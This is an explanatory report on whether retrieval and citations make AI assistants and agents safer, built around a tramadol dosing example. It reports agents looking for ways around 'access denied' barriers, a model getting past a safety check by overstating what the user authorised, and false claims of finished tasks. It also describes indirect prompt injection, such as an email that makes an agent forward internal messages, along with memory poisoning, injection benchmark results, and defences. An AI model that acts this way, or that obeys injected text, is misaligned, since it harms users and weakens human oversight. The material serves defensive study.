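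A corpus is easier than a model to contaminate after deployment, but it is also easier to inspect and clean. Suppose 20 questions a day involve the poisoned fact. If staff find and delete a false document after three days, it can affect 60 answers. If the same error stays in a model for nine months, or about 270 days, it can affect 5,400. Attackers would have to poison the corpus 90 times as often to affect as many answers.

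That advantage depends on someone checking the corpus. If nobody does, a false label could also stay there for nine months, and the hospital would have a system that is easier to attack but no quicker to repair. On the open web, an operator can block a false page within minutes of finding it, but the same text may reappear on another site the next day.

Retrieval doesn't remove the risk from poisoned training data. But models tend to follow the passages they receive, so a retrieved drug label can correct a false dose learned in training or, just as easily, replace a correct dose with a false one. There is therefore a good case that retrieval from a small, regularly checked collection is safer from poisoning than memory, but not that unrestricted web search is.

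## Agents that act on what they retrieve

An AI agent is a model that can call tools, which are software functions for tasks such as searching a database, sending a message or placing an order. A citation can prevent harm from an agent's mistake only if a person or a program checks it before the agent acts. If a chatbot gives a wrong dose, a pharmacist can still compare it with the label, but an agent's order may reach the pharmacy before anyone opens the citation. The same is true of payments, deleted files and emails.

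Agents also change the choice between memory and retrieval. No model can recall a patient's latest blood test from training, so an agent that renews prescriptions has to retrieve some of its facts. The open questions are which other facts it may take from memory and how far it should trust the text it retrieves.

### One task, step by step

Suppose a clinic's agent handles a request to renew tramadol for the patient whose clearance is 25 mL/min. The right order would be at most 100 mg every 12 hours, or 200 mg a day.

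| Step | Where the facts come from | A possible failure |
|---|---|---|
| Read the request | Retrieval | The agent treats text in the message as an instruction |
| Open the patient's record | Retrieval | It opens the record of another patient with the same name |
| Check kidney function | Retrieval | It uses last year's result, from before the kidneys got worse |
| Find the dose limit | Retrieval or memory | It recalls the general maximum of 400 mg |
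| Apply the clinic's usual practice | The agent's stored notes | A note from an earlier session is wrong |
| Fill in the order | Memory of how the tool works, or its manual | It enters the daily total in a field meant for a single dose |
| Confirm the order | Retrieval (the tool's reply) | It misses an error message and reports success |

A mistake in filling in the drug order is easy to overlook. If the limit is 200 mg a day and the agent enters 200 mg every 12 hours, the patient gets double the limit. The agent could make this mistake even after finding the right patient, test result and section of the label, and its citation would still be accurate.

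Small error rates add up over the steps of a task, as they do over the claims in a long answer. If each of the seven steps independently succeeds 99% of the time, the agent gets all seven right about 93% of the time.

### When the agent relies on memory

Models learn how common tools work from training text, but the installed version of a tool may be newer than that text. An agent may therefore use an outdated command or invent a parameter (a named value passed to the tool). Many tools reject unknown parameters, which makes the mistake obvious, but others ignore them. An agent that adds an imaginary "preview only" option to an order could therefore place the order by mistake.

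An agent that changes a server's settings faces the same problem with packages, the code that programs depend on. If it tries to install a package whose name it made up, the installation usually fails. But an attacker who knows which names models tend to invent can publish malicious code under one of them. The installation then succeeds, and the attacker's code runs on the server.

Retrieval is a good remedy for most of these errors. The agent can read the manual for the installed version, and software can reject any call that doesn't match the tool's schema, a machine-readable list of its parameters. An operator can also limit installations to approved packages. A schema wouldn't catch the tramadol mistake, though, because 200 is a valid number for a single dose.

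Newer models seem to make fewer errors of this general kind. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 was less likely than earlier models to hallucinate inputs or falsely claim to have finished a task. OpenAI tested its models on coding tasks chosen to provoke false reports, such as claims about tools the model could use or checks it had run. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-6 Astra made misleading claims a quarter as often as GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither company's comparison shows how often the models get a command or parameter wrong.

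Errors with retrieved records are also hard to isolate. OpenAI tested agents on deliberately difficult tasks in simulated office software, with ambiguous instructions, complex permissions and similar-looking items. Every task could be completed safely, but GPT-5.6 Sol caused an unintended outcome, such as an unauthorised payment, in 18.8% of cases, compared with 3.4% for GPT-6 Astra. The results don't separate outcomes caused by wrong records from those with other causes.

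### When retrieved text becomes an instruction

Indirect prompt injection happens when a model treats text in a retrieved document or tool result as an instruction. This can happen because the model receives the user's request and the retrieved material as one stream of text and has no fully reliable way to tell which parts to obey. An injected instruction can replace the whole task, not just corrupt one fact as a false dose planted in a corpus does.

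Anthropic gives the example of an email with hidden instructions to forward the last month of internal messages to the attacker. When a user asks an agent to summarise the inbox, the agent follows those instructions. The attacker doesn't need to choose a victim, because the same email can go to a thousand people.

Answering from memory doesn't remove this risk, since an agent that handles email has to read email. As with poisoning, though, a manual the operator has stored is safer than one found on the open web.

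According to *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), agents are more exposed to prompt injection than chatbots with web search because agents read from more sources, use the result of one tool call in the next, and act with less supervision. The paper cites a 2024 test in which injections worked on GPT-4 24% to 47% of the time.

The best current models do much better. The table shows results that developers reported in September 2026 on a benchmark by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security. The benchmark's attacks come from public competitions, and the rate is the chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds.

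| Model | Attack success within 15 attempts | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.0% | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 5 | 4.8% | Anthropic |
| Claude Fable 5 | 6.5% | Anthropic |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.5% | OpenAI |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 9.2% | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.0% | OpenAI |

Most of the other companies' models in Anthropic's comparison scored between 24% and 53%. The two developers used slightly different sets of attacks and different safeguards, so small gaps between their figures mean little.

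Claude Fable 5.1 followed an injected instruction in only 5 of 7,124 attempts, or about 0.07%. Even that may be too many for an attack that costs almost nothing to repeat. If an attacker sent an equally effective email to 1,000 inboxes, and the outcomes were independent, the chance of compromising at least one agent would be:

1 − 0.9993^1000 ≈ 50%

The risk also depends on how the agent works. Attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded within 15 attempts 4.1% of the time when it operated a computer through the screen, 0.3% when it wrote code and 0.0% when it called tools directly. These differences are rough because there were only five successes in total.

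Anthropic warns that fixed sets of attacks can give false reassurance, because real attackers invent new ones. Gray Swan also has an automated attacker, Shade, that learns from experience. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how Gray Swan recorded 85 real agent tasks, inserted Shade's text at a point an outsider could reach, and replayed each task from there on the model under test. Shade had trained against Claude models, so the report advises caution in comparing different models. OpenAI's internal tests have a related weakness, because GPT-6 Astra was trained with the same kind of automated attacker that the tests used. It resisted 99.79% of indirect injections, up from 96.23%.

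Academic tests on other models found higher rates. In *INFUSE* (2026), an average of 19.6% of attacks succeeded when a model judged the results, and 15.4% when a rule-based check was used. The rate was 8.4% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 41.9% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Preview, both small models. Models that resisted an attack didn't always finish the task. Haiku completed 75.0% of tasks without an attack but only 52.6% under attack, so an injection could still stop a patient's renewal.

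In *LivePI* (2026), attacks by email succeeded between 2% and 20% of the time, depending on the model. The study concludes that stronger models alone may not solve the problem. New versions are also not always more resistant than the ones before them. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* found that Mythos 5 and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking injections, and criticised Anthropic for reporting this beneath a reassuring headline.

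Some injected text makes a false claim instead of giving an obvious command. A support ticket might state that a manager has approved a server change when the person who wrote the ticket made that up. *NetInjectBench* (2026) tests whether agents that manage computer networks act on approvals that appear only in tickets, logs or similar documents. False approvals may remain a problem even as resistance to ordinary injections improves. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 accepted claims of authorisation it couldn't verify somewhat more readily than Opus 5 did. Operators should therefore keep approvals in a system that people who write tickets can't edit.

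### Retrieval can weaken refusals

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, such as a request for instructions for making a weapon. Retrieved text can undermine that training even when it contains no commands. This matters more for an agent, which may carry out a request it should have refused.

*RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (An, Zhang and Dredze, 2025) tested 11 models on 5,592 harmful questions, with and without five paragraphs from Wikipedia. Eight of the models gave many more unsafe answers with retrieval. For Llama-3-8B, the share of unsafe answers rose from 0.3% to 9.2%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the most robust, with very low rates in every condition.

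The obvious explanation is that some paragraphs contained dangerous information, but only 5.3% of the retrieved sets did. When the paragraphs were safe, Llama-3-8B still gave an unsafe answer 7.9% of the time. Safe paragraphs were so much more common that they accounted for most of its unsafe answers:

(0.947 × 7.9) / (0.947 × 7.9 + 0.053 × 31.5) ≈ 82%

The 31.5 in the formula is the percentage of unsafe answers when the paragraphs were unsafe.

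An and colleagues noticed two patterns in these answers. Sometimes a model put harmless information to a harmful use, for example by turning a passage about police GPS trackers into advice on escaping the police. Sometimes it added dangerous details from memory, despite instructions to use only the documents. The researchers suspect that models give these answers because a request to summarise sources differs too much from the requests they learned to refuse.

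In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) tested these explanations more directly by choosing the documents themselves. They asked five small open models 346 harmful questions under four conditions. The table shows how often each model gave the correct, and therefore potentially dangerous, answer.

| Model | No documents | Document with the answer | Same topic, no answer | Random documents |
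|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 25.7% | 74.9% | 8.7% | 2.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.4% | 41.3% | 4.3% | 0.3% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 26.0% | 90.7% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
| Phi-4-14B | 10.4% | 41.0% | 12.7% | 3.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 15.9% | 82.9% | 17.3% | 2.3% |

A document that contained the answer made every model much more likely to give it. This can happen without an attacker, since all the documents came from Wikipedia. Documents on the same topic but without the answer had a much weaker effect. When automated judges rated how harmful the answers were, these documents clearly raised the rate of harmful answers only for Qwen. In one example, Qwen noted that the documents lacked the information, then described how to disperse a chemical agent anyway.

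The models gave the safest answers with random documents, which suggests that extra text alone doesn't weaken refusals. But they often declined because the documents didn't contain the answer, not because the request was dangerous. A developer who tests refusals with an unrelated corpus could therefore overestimate how safe the system is.

The two studies differ on how much harm safe documents do. They used different models, and An and colleagues used automated judges to decide which documents were safe, so some of their "safe" paragraphs may have contained useful details. Neither study tested the strongest current models. Indira Saravanan and Fraser avoided commercial models because the questions would have broken the companies' terms of service. But both studies show that a model's refusals without documents poorly predict its refusals with them.

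### Notes that last beyond one session

Many agents save notes about past tasks and retrieve them later. This persistent memory is separate from the facts in the model's weights and works more like a corpus that the agent writes for itself. A mistake in it can spread to later tasks. Suppose the clinic's agent misreads an email and saves the note "renew tramadol at 400 mg a day for all patients". The agent may retrieve that note for every later renewal, long after the email has left its context.

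An attacker can also create such entries without direct access to the agent's memory. In an attack called MINJA, the attacker uses the agent in the ordinary way but words the requests so that it stores a harmful example.

Tan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *MemAudit*, propose a way to find the responsible entries after something has gone wrong. The method has three steps:

1. Replay the harmful event with one retrieved entry removed at a time, and measure how much less harmful the result is. This gives the entry's influence.
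2. Compare all entries with others on similar subjects, and give a higher inconsistency score to those that contradict their neighbours.
3. Combine the two scores, after putting them on the same scale, and delete the entries that rank highest:

suspicion = 0.6 × influence + 0.4 × inconsistency

If the agent orders 400 mg with the bad note and 200 mg without it, the note has a high influence on the dose. The note also contradicts other notes about patients with poor kidney function.

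The researchers tested the method on a question-answering agent and a shopping agent. In the shopping test, planted memories led the agent to buy a particular brand when a user asked for a toothbrush. With GPT-4o as the underlying model, deleting the suspicious entries cut the attack's success rate from 83.3% to 0% for shopping and from 70% to 0% for question answering. Deleting the same number of entries at random didn't help. In the question-answering test, 32% of attacks still worked when suspicious entries were identified by influence alone, and 46% when they were identified by inconsistency alone.

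The method breaks down when many entries are bad. It worked on the question-answering agent when 20% of entries were poisoned, but at 25% the attack succeeded 60% of the time after the clean-up. If two notes both recommend 400 mg, removing either one changes nothing, so neither appears influential. The bad notes also agree with each other, so they look less inconsistent. Tan and colleagues suggest restoring an earlier copy of the whole memory in such cases.

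These tests were also easier than real use. The software that scored harm was given the exact outcomes the attack was meant to produce, while a clinic would first have to notice that a dose was wrong. The researchers measured success on the same tasks they used to find the bad entries. The results also depended heavily on the 0.6 weight. At 0.4 or 0.8, about 30% of attacks on GPT-4o still worked in both tests. Replaying an event also requires knowing which entries the agent retrieved, so the operator has to log them or be able to reconstruct the search.

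### Safeguards before the agent acts

**Separating data from instructions.** Software can label retrieved text as untrusted, one of the defences that Natanzi and Tang list. But the label is itself only text, and the model may still follow instructions in the material it marks. In a stronger design, a model without access to tools reads the patient's message and fills in fixed fields such as the drug and the dose. The agent that places orders sees only those fields, so hidden instructions can't reach it, though a false dose still can.

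In some products, Anthropic checks tool results for injected instructions before the model acts on them. A second check blocks potentially dangerous tool calls, so an attack has to get past both.

An agent that is only gathering information doesn't need permission to change anything. Tenten, in a company blog post, recommends read-only access by default, with separate permission for writing, deleting and sending messages outside the organisation. The operator should enforce these limits through the agent's login rights, because models sometimes try to get around a barrier. In one OpenAI test where agents met obstacles such as an "access denied" error, GPT-5.6 Sol looked for another way to complete the task in 64% of runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in 19%. Read-only access doesn't prevent leaks if the agent can also send data out, for example in a web request.

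**Checking the live record.** Just before an irreversible step, ordinary software can fetch the record again and compare it with the order. For the tramadol renewal, it could check the patient's name and date of birth, find the latest kidney result and calculate the daily total:

200 mg × 2 doses = 400 mg, against a limit of 200 mg

This would catch the misused dose field, which neither the citation nor the schema revealed, as well as an agent that had recalled the wrong limit or used an old test result. It wouldn't catch an error in the live record itself.

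**Showing the evidence at approval.** A system can also require a person's approval before certain actions. OpenAI tested this in its simulated office by giving agents a policy on when to stop and ask the user. The table shows how often unintended outcomes occurred with and without the policy.

| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, policy |
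|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any unintended outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data leak | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Unauthorised outside message | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |

The policy helped most with transactions, where it is clear when the agent should ask for approval. It didn't reduce GPT-6 Astra's data leaks, perhaps because an agent can leak data during a step that doesn't look like a decision. Some failures remained in both models, so software should block high-risk actions until someone approves them, instead of relying on the agent to ask.

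The approval request also needs enough information for a sound decision. Tenten recommends showing the target of the action, its scope and the expected change. A prescriber who sees only "Renew tramadol?" can't tell whether the agent has made a mistake. A better request would show:

- the patient's name, date of birth and record number
- the latest clearance result and its date
- the passage from the label that gives the limit for that result
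- the current and proposed doses, with daily totals
- who asked for the renewal, and how the system verified it

Software should copy these details directly from the sources. An agent that opens the wrong record will probably write a convincing summary of the wrong patient. Anthropic's monitoring also found that Mythos 5.1 got around a safety check or broken permission control in fewer than 0.01% of its outputs, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised.

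A fixed list of required evidence also exposes gaps. If the agent never looked for a kidney result, its summary might not mention kidneys, but the approval screen would show an empty field for the clearance.

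## What can be reconstructed after an error

An approval screen gives someone a chance to stop an agent's wrong order. When a mistake gets through anyway, someone has to work out how it happened. Auditability is how well an investigator can answer four questions after an error:

1. What did the system see?
2. What did it rely on?
3. Can the investigator reproduce the result?
4. What must change to prevent a repeat?

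Suppose a pharmacist asks the assistant for the maximum daily dose of tramadol for a patient whose creatinine clearance is 25 mL/min. The assistant answers "400 mg", and the patient later stops breathing normally. The table shows what an investigator could learn under each design if the hospital had kept good records.

| Question | Answer from memory | Answer with retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| What did it see? | The prompt, but usually not the training text | The prompt and every retrieved passage |
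| What did it rely on? | Unknown, unless someone can trace the training data | Uncertain, but the investigator can change a passage and try again |
| Can the investigator reproduce it? | Yes, with the same model, prompt and settings | Yes, but only with the same passages as well |
| What must change? | The model, or how the hospital uses it | The input, corpus, search, prompt or model, depending on which failed |

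Answers from memory are somewhat easier to reproduce, because fewer things can change between the error and the investigation. But reproducing an error doesn't explain it. Asking the model why it answered 400 mg isn't a reliable way to find the cause, because its reply is newly generated text that may not describe how it produced the original answer.

A single rerun also proves little, since many systems choose their words partly at random. If the assistant gives the wrong dose 2% of the time, one rerun will almost certainly look fine. The chance of seeing the error at least once in 100 independent reruns is much higher:

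1 − 0.98^100 ≈ 87%

Retrieval has a clearer advantage on the fourth question, because its records can show which step failed.

| What the investigator finds | Likely cause | What to fix |
|---|---|---|
| The question didn't mention the patient's kidneys | Missing input | The form, or the connection to patient records |
| The corpus doesn't contain the kidney limit | A gap in the corpus | Add the full label |
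| The corpus contains the limit, but the model never received it | A failed search | The search query or the retriever |
| The model received a label that gives 400 mg for everyone | A false or altered document | Remove it and look for copies |
| The model received the 200 mg limit | The model ignored or misread it | The prompt or model, or add a separate dose check |

If the assistant had answered from memory, the investigator could still notice a missing kidney result. In the other four cases, the investigator would have only a good question and a bad answer, with no separate faults to repair.

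### What a provenance record should contain

A provenance record is a log of which sources, in which versions, a system saw when it produced an answer. To be useful in the tramadol case, it would need at least the following:

| Part of the record | Example | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Question and search query | The pharmacist gave a clearance of 25, but the system searched for "tramadol maximum dose" | The search dropped the detail that mattered |
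| Passages, in order | Section 2.1, then the storage instructions | The kidney limit never reached the model |
| Document versions | The label revised in October 2025, with a hash | Whether the text was current, and whether anyone has altered it since |
| Model version and settings | The exact release, not just the product's name | Whether an update changed the answer |
| Full prompt | The hospital's instructions and any earlier messages | Whether an instruction or an earlier answer misled the model |
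| Answer and citations | "400 mg a day", with a link to section 2.1 | Whether the citation supported the claim |

A hash is a short code that software calculates from a file. Changing even one character of the file almost always changes the code, so an investigator can confirm that a saved label is the one the system used. The order of the passages matters because passages in some positions in the prompt may influence the model's answer more than others.

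Abbas and colleagues point out that an answer can also depend on a routing decision, a tool call or a stored memory, so a complete record would include those too. A legal research tool should save what the citator reported about a case when the tool answered, since a court may overrule that case a month later.

Storing all this takes little space. If each record takes 20 kilobytes, a hospital that handles 1,000 questions a day would add about 7 gigabytes a year. Privacy is the harder problem, because the records contain patients' details and the hospital has to control who can read them and decide when to delete them.

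A link is a poor substitute for the saved text because it leads to the page as it is now. Suppose the assistant correctly answers "200 mg" in May, and the limit on the label falls to 150 mg in June. An investigator who follows the link in July will think the assistant misquoted the label. Similarly, if the assistant copies a wrong dose from a website and the publisher later corrects the page, the assistant will seem to have invented the dose.

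Even a full log doesn't show what influenced the model's answer. The model may have produced 400 mg from memory and cited section 2.1 only because it matched. But an investigator can use the log to rebuild the original prompt and run the change-the-source test by editing the dose in the passage.

### Tracing a remembered answer to its training data

For an answer from memory, the nearest equivalent to opening the source would be finding the training documents behind it. One way to look for them is with influence functions, which estimate how the model's answer would change if a particular document had counted slightly more in training:

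influence = g(answer) · H⁻¹ g(document)

The gradient g(document) lists how a small change in each weight would affect the log of the probability the model gives the document's text. The gradient g(answer) does the same for the wrong answer. H describes how sharply the training error curves around the current weights, which determines how far a little extra training on the document would move the weights.

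Suppose a model has only two weights, and ignore H. If the gradients are (2, 1) for the answer "400 mg" and (3, −1) for a document, the influence is:

(2 × 3) + (1 × −1) = 5

The score is positive, so training on this document made the answer more likely. A document with the gradient (−1, 1) would score −1, so training on it would have made the answer slightly less likely.

This takes a lot of storage and computing for real models. A single gradient for a model with 8 billion weights takes up about 16 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. Storing one for each of 100 million documents would take 1.6 billion gigabytes, so researchers compress the gradients or examine only a shortlist of documents. Calculating a gradient for every document also takes roughly as much computing as another pass through the training data.

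In 2023, Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic applied influence functions to models with up to 52 billion weights. The influence on a typical answer was spread over many training documents, and in larger models the most influential ones tended to share the answer's theme more than its wording. This makes it less likely that an investigator could trace an error to one document. The wrong dose in the tramadol case could come from thousands of accurate statements that the general maximum is 400 mg, in which case there would be no false document to find.

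Searching for matching text takes much less computation. In 2025, the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, released OLMoTrace, a tool that compares an answer with trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) of training text. It finds long word-for-word matches, usually within seconds. It can do this because the institute publishes the training data for its OLMo models.

Matching text in a training document does not prove that the document caused the answer. The model may have learned the dose from documents that worded it differently, and the matching document may have made no difference. The OLMoTrace paper warns users not to treat matches as causes of an answer or as evidence for it.

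In a 2024 study, Chang and colleagues traced facts in a model with 8 billion weights back to a training set of more than 160 billion tokens. Keyword search was better at finding passages that stated a fact, while a gradient-based method was better at finding passages that made the model more likely to produce it. Some of the influential passages didn't state the fact and only reinforced general patterns, such as which names are common. The two kinds of passage overlapped more as models grew and trained on more text.

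A match in the training data can still be a useful lead. If an assistant gave an odd limit, such as 260 mg, and only one website in the data contained that limit, an investigator would know where to look first.

A developer can also train a model to name its sources. In 2024, Khalifa and colleagues gave each training document an identifier, taught a small model to link each identifier to the facts in its document, and then trained the model to give the identifier with its answer. This worked on artificial data without greatly harming the model's general ability to predict text, but it depended on showing the model varied versions of the documents.

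*Cite Pretrain*, a 2025 study, extended the idea to real documents and models with up to 7 billion weights. Restating each fact in many ways raised citation precision by up to 30% compared with only attaching identifiers. Results were still improving when the added text reached 16 times the length of the original, so good citations could make training much more expensive. The model recalls the identifier from memory, so it can cite the wrong document, and someone still has to open the document to check.

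Few hospitals could use any of these methods today. Influence functions require the weights and the training data, text matching requires the training data, and source naming requires the developer to plan for it before training. The companies behind the strongest models generally publish neither their weights nor their training data, and most developers who release weights keep the data private. A hospital that rents a model can save its own prompts and answers, but it has to rely on the developer to trace an answer back to the training data.

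### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act covers logs, transparency and human oversight of high-risk systems in Articles 12 to 14. None of the three applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed them to two dates:

- 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include helping judges to research the law. A private lawyer's research tool is not on that list.
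- 2 August 2028 for AI in products that fall under the laws listed in Annex I, including medical devices. This would be the date for a dosing assistant if it counts as a medical device that needs a third-party assessment.

A system already on the market by the relevant date has to comply only if its design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The rules for medical AI could also become lighter, because the European Commission has to specify by 2 August 2027 where product laws already give equal protection, which would allow it to limit some of the Act's requirements.

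Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, the logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system once it is in use. Displaying a link beside each answer wouldn't meet this requirement, because it doesn't record events in a log.

The Act is less clear on whether the log must include the retrieved passages. It sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition at a distance, where logs must include the reference database the system searched. It has no matching rule for the corpus that a medical assistant searches. The appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping* also notes the lack of specific guidance on what data to record.

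The best argument for saving the passages a system retrieves is that Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires a level of traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose of the system". Without those passages, an investigator can't tell whether the search missed the right answer or the model failed to use it. But a system that answers from memory could probably comply by logging its prompts, answers and model version, so the Act doesn't require retrieval.

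The minimum storage period may also be too short. Providers must keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other laws provide otherwise, according to activeMind.legal's *Article 19*. Organisations that use the system have a similar duty. Abtahi and colleagues estimated that hospitals would commonly take 6 to 12 months to notice a poisoned system, so a hospital that kept logs for only six months might delete the evidence before anyone looked.

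Article 13 concerns how well the organisation using a system can understand it. According to the European Commission's *Article 13* page, the system must come with instructions that cover its purpose, tested accuracy and known risks. Where applicable, the instructions must also describe features that help explain its output and how to collect and interpret its logs. Citations could be one of those features, but a hospital can't learn from a link to the tramadol label how often the assistant gets doses wrong for patients with kidney problems.

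Under Article 14, people must be able to oversee the system effectively while it is in use. The European Commission's *Article 14* page lists what overseers must be able to do, including:

- understand the system's abilities and limits, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
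- stop the system safely

Citations help most with interpreting an answer. They may help a pharmacist decide to override an answer, but they don't provide a way to override it, and they can't stop an agent that is already placing orders.

### What the FDA asks of clinical software

In the United States, citations can affect whether the FDA treats software as a medical device in the first place. A 2016 law excludes some software that supports clinical decisions, and the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is the agency's current guidance on which products qualify. The guidance is not binding. Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a transcript of the version issued on 29 January, gives four criteria, all of which the software must meet:

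1. It doesn't analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from diagnostic or monitoring equipment.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a laboratory result or an approved drug label.
3. It supports a health professional's decision without replacing that person's judgement.
4. It is intended to let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, and so not rely primarily on them.

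A tramadol assistant for pharmacists could plausibly meet the first three criteria. A single kidney result counts as medical information, and the FDA's examples of suitable software include software that recommends how to use a prescription drug in line with its current label. An assistant that retrieved an old label would not fit that example. A version for patients would not qualify, because the exclusion covers only software for health professionals.

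The fourth criterion is the one that citations help with. The FDA recommends that users can identify and open the sources behind a recommendation, for example a clinical guideline with its date or version. But it also recommends giving them:

- the software's purpose, and the users and patients it is for
- the information it needs about the patient
- a plain-language account of how it works, what data it relies on and how well it did in clinical studies
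- anything missing or unexpected in this patient's data

The last item matters in the tramadol case because an assistant that cited section 2.1 accurately, but didn't mention that it had no recent kidney result, would leave the pharmacist without the fact needed to judge the answer. The FDA also suggests showing how the software applied its sources to the patient. "Clearance 25 mL/min, below the label's cutoff of 30, so the limit is 200 mg a day" would show this much more clearly than a link to a long document. More links aren't necessarily better, since the FDA advises developers to avoid information overload and put the most important information first.

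Citations alone would therefore not satisfy the fourth criterion, but it would be harder to satisfy with a system that answers from memory. Its developer could describe the training data in general terms, but a pharmacist could not use that description to find where the 400 mg dose came from. The FDA accepts other approaches if they allow independent review. A system that answers from memory and then finds a supporting label might qualify, since the pharmacist could check the dose against the label.

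The FDA considers that a clinician making a critical, time-sensitive decision is unlikely to have time to review the basis for a recommendation, so software intended for such decisions fails the fourth criterion however good its sources are. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), a law firm's note, points out that the agency has not explained when a decision counts as time-critical. An emergency doctor's decision about how to treat an opioid overdose would surely count, but the decisions of a pharmacist with a queue of patients might not.

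Software that fails a criterion is not illegal. The FDA treats it as a device, which may then need the agency's clearance or approval, although the FDA chooses not to enforce those requirements for some lower-risk products. The rules for devices that use generative AI may change. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to assess such devices before sale and monitor them afterwards, and it had received hundreds by early November, according to Reuter (2026), in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*

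The fourth criterion depends on what the software is intended to let clinicians do, and a clinician who can open the label might not open it. The FDA acknowledges automation bias and notes that some developers may need to test their software with users, but it doesn't set a minimum share of errors that users must catch.

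## Whether people check the citations

The fifth premise of the argument for citable retrieval is that a person will read the sources and catch errors. In experiments and browsing data, most people don't open most citations, and those who open one still miss many errors.

### How citations change trust

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, had 303 people each ask a chatbot ten questions of their choice. GPT-4 wrote the answers, and participants rated their trust in each one from 1 to 10. Some people saw no citations, while others saw one or five. The citations linked either to web pages that matched the answer or to random pages from other participants' questions.

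Citations raised trust even when they were random, though relevant ones raised it more. Five citations earned no more trust than one.

Participants checked only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had citations, just under 10%. Checking meant hovering over a citation, which displayed its web address, so even these people may not have read the source. When participants checked random citations, they gave the answers an average rating of 7.55, about the same as the 7.73 for answers without citations. This suggests that random citations gained trust mainly from people who didn't look at them.

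Ding and colleagues did not score the answers for accuracy, so the results don't show how many false answers people accepted. People gave lower ratings to the answers they checked, but they may have checked them because they already had doubts.

Citation rate is a poor guide to accuracy too. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) compared six chatbots on questions about the news. GPT-5 had the second-highest citation rate (97.8%) but ranked fifth for accuracy (85.0%), while Gemini 3 Pro had the lowest citation rate (84.7%) and ranked third for accuracy (93.7%). With six chatbots, though, the study could have detected only a very strong relationship.

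### Whether sources help people catch errors

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) measured whether people accepted wrong answers. They gave 308 US adults eight difficult questions each, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. A fictional AI called Theta answered each question first and was right half the time. Its answers came with links to three real, relevant web pages, an explanation (a paragraph of supporting detail), both, or neither.

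| What came with Theta's answer | Participants correct when Theta was right | Participants correct when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| Both | 79.9% | 23.1% |

Sources helped people accept Theta's right answers and reject its wrong ones. Explanations made people agree with Theta more often whether it was right or wrong, and adding an explanation to the sources removed most of the sources' benefit when Theta was wrong. This matters because most chatbots give an explanation by default.

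Which format is best overall depends on how often the AI is right. Call that share a. Compared with showing both, showing only sources gains 8.7 points when the AI is wrong and loses 6.5 points when it is right, so it produces more correct answers when:

8.7 × (1 − a) > 6.5 × a

This holds only when the system's accuracy, a, is below about 57%. If people behaved the same way with a more accurate system, the format with both would give the most correct answers, even though people would miss more of the system's mistakes. A hospital that cares most about rare, dangerous errors might therefore choose a different format from a company that wants the highest average score.

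Participants clicked on a source in only 25.8% of the cases where they had one, and 189 of the 308 never clicked on any. They were about as likely to click on sources for right answers (26.6%) as for wrong ones (25.0%).

When Theta was wrong, participants who clicked on a source answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who didn't. More careful people may have been more likely to click, so the sources may not explain the whole gap. People who opened a source still got almost two-thirds of these questions wrong, although the sources tended to be accurate. People also took about twice as long to answer when they clicked, 2.11 minutes compared with 1.08.

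Participants missed errors they could have caught without opening a source. Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but its population figures, about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, put the share at roughly half. Participants answered correctly 30.3% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 16.7% of the time when it didn't.

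Sources also made people more confident in their final answers. When Theta was wrong and gave no explanation, adding sources raised average confidence from 4.92 to 5.43 out of 7, although more than two-thirds of the final answers people gave with sources were still wrong.

### How often people open sources

People seem to check even less in everyday use. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) analysed the web browsing of 900 US adults during March 2025. When Google showed an AI-written summary above its results, people clicked on one of the summary's sources in about 1% of visits. They also ended their browsing session on 26% of these pages, compared with 16% of pages without a summary.

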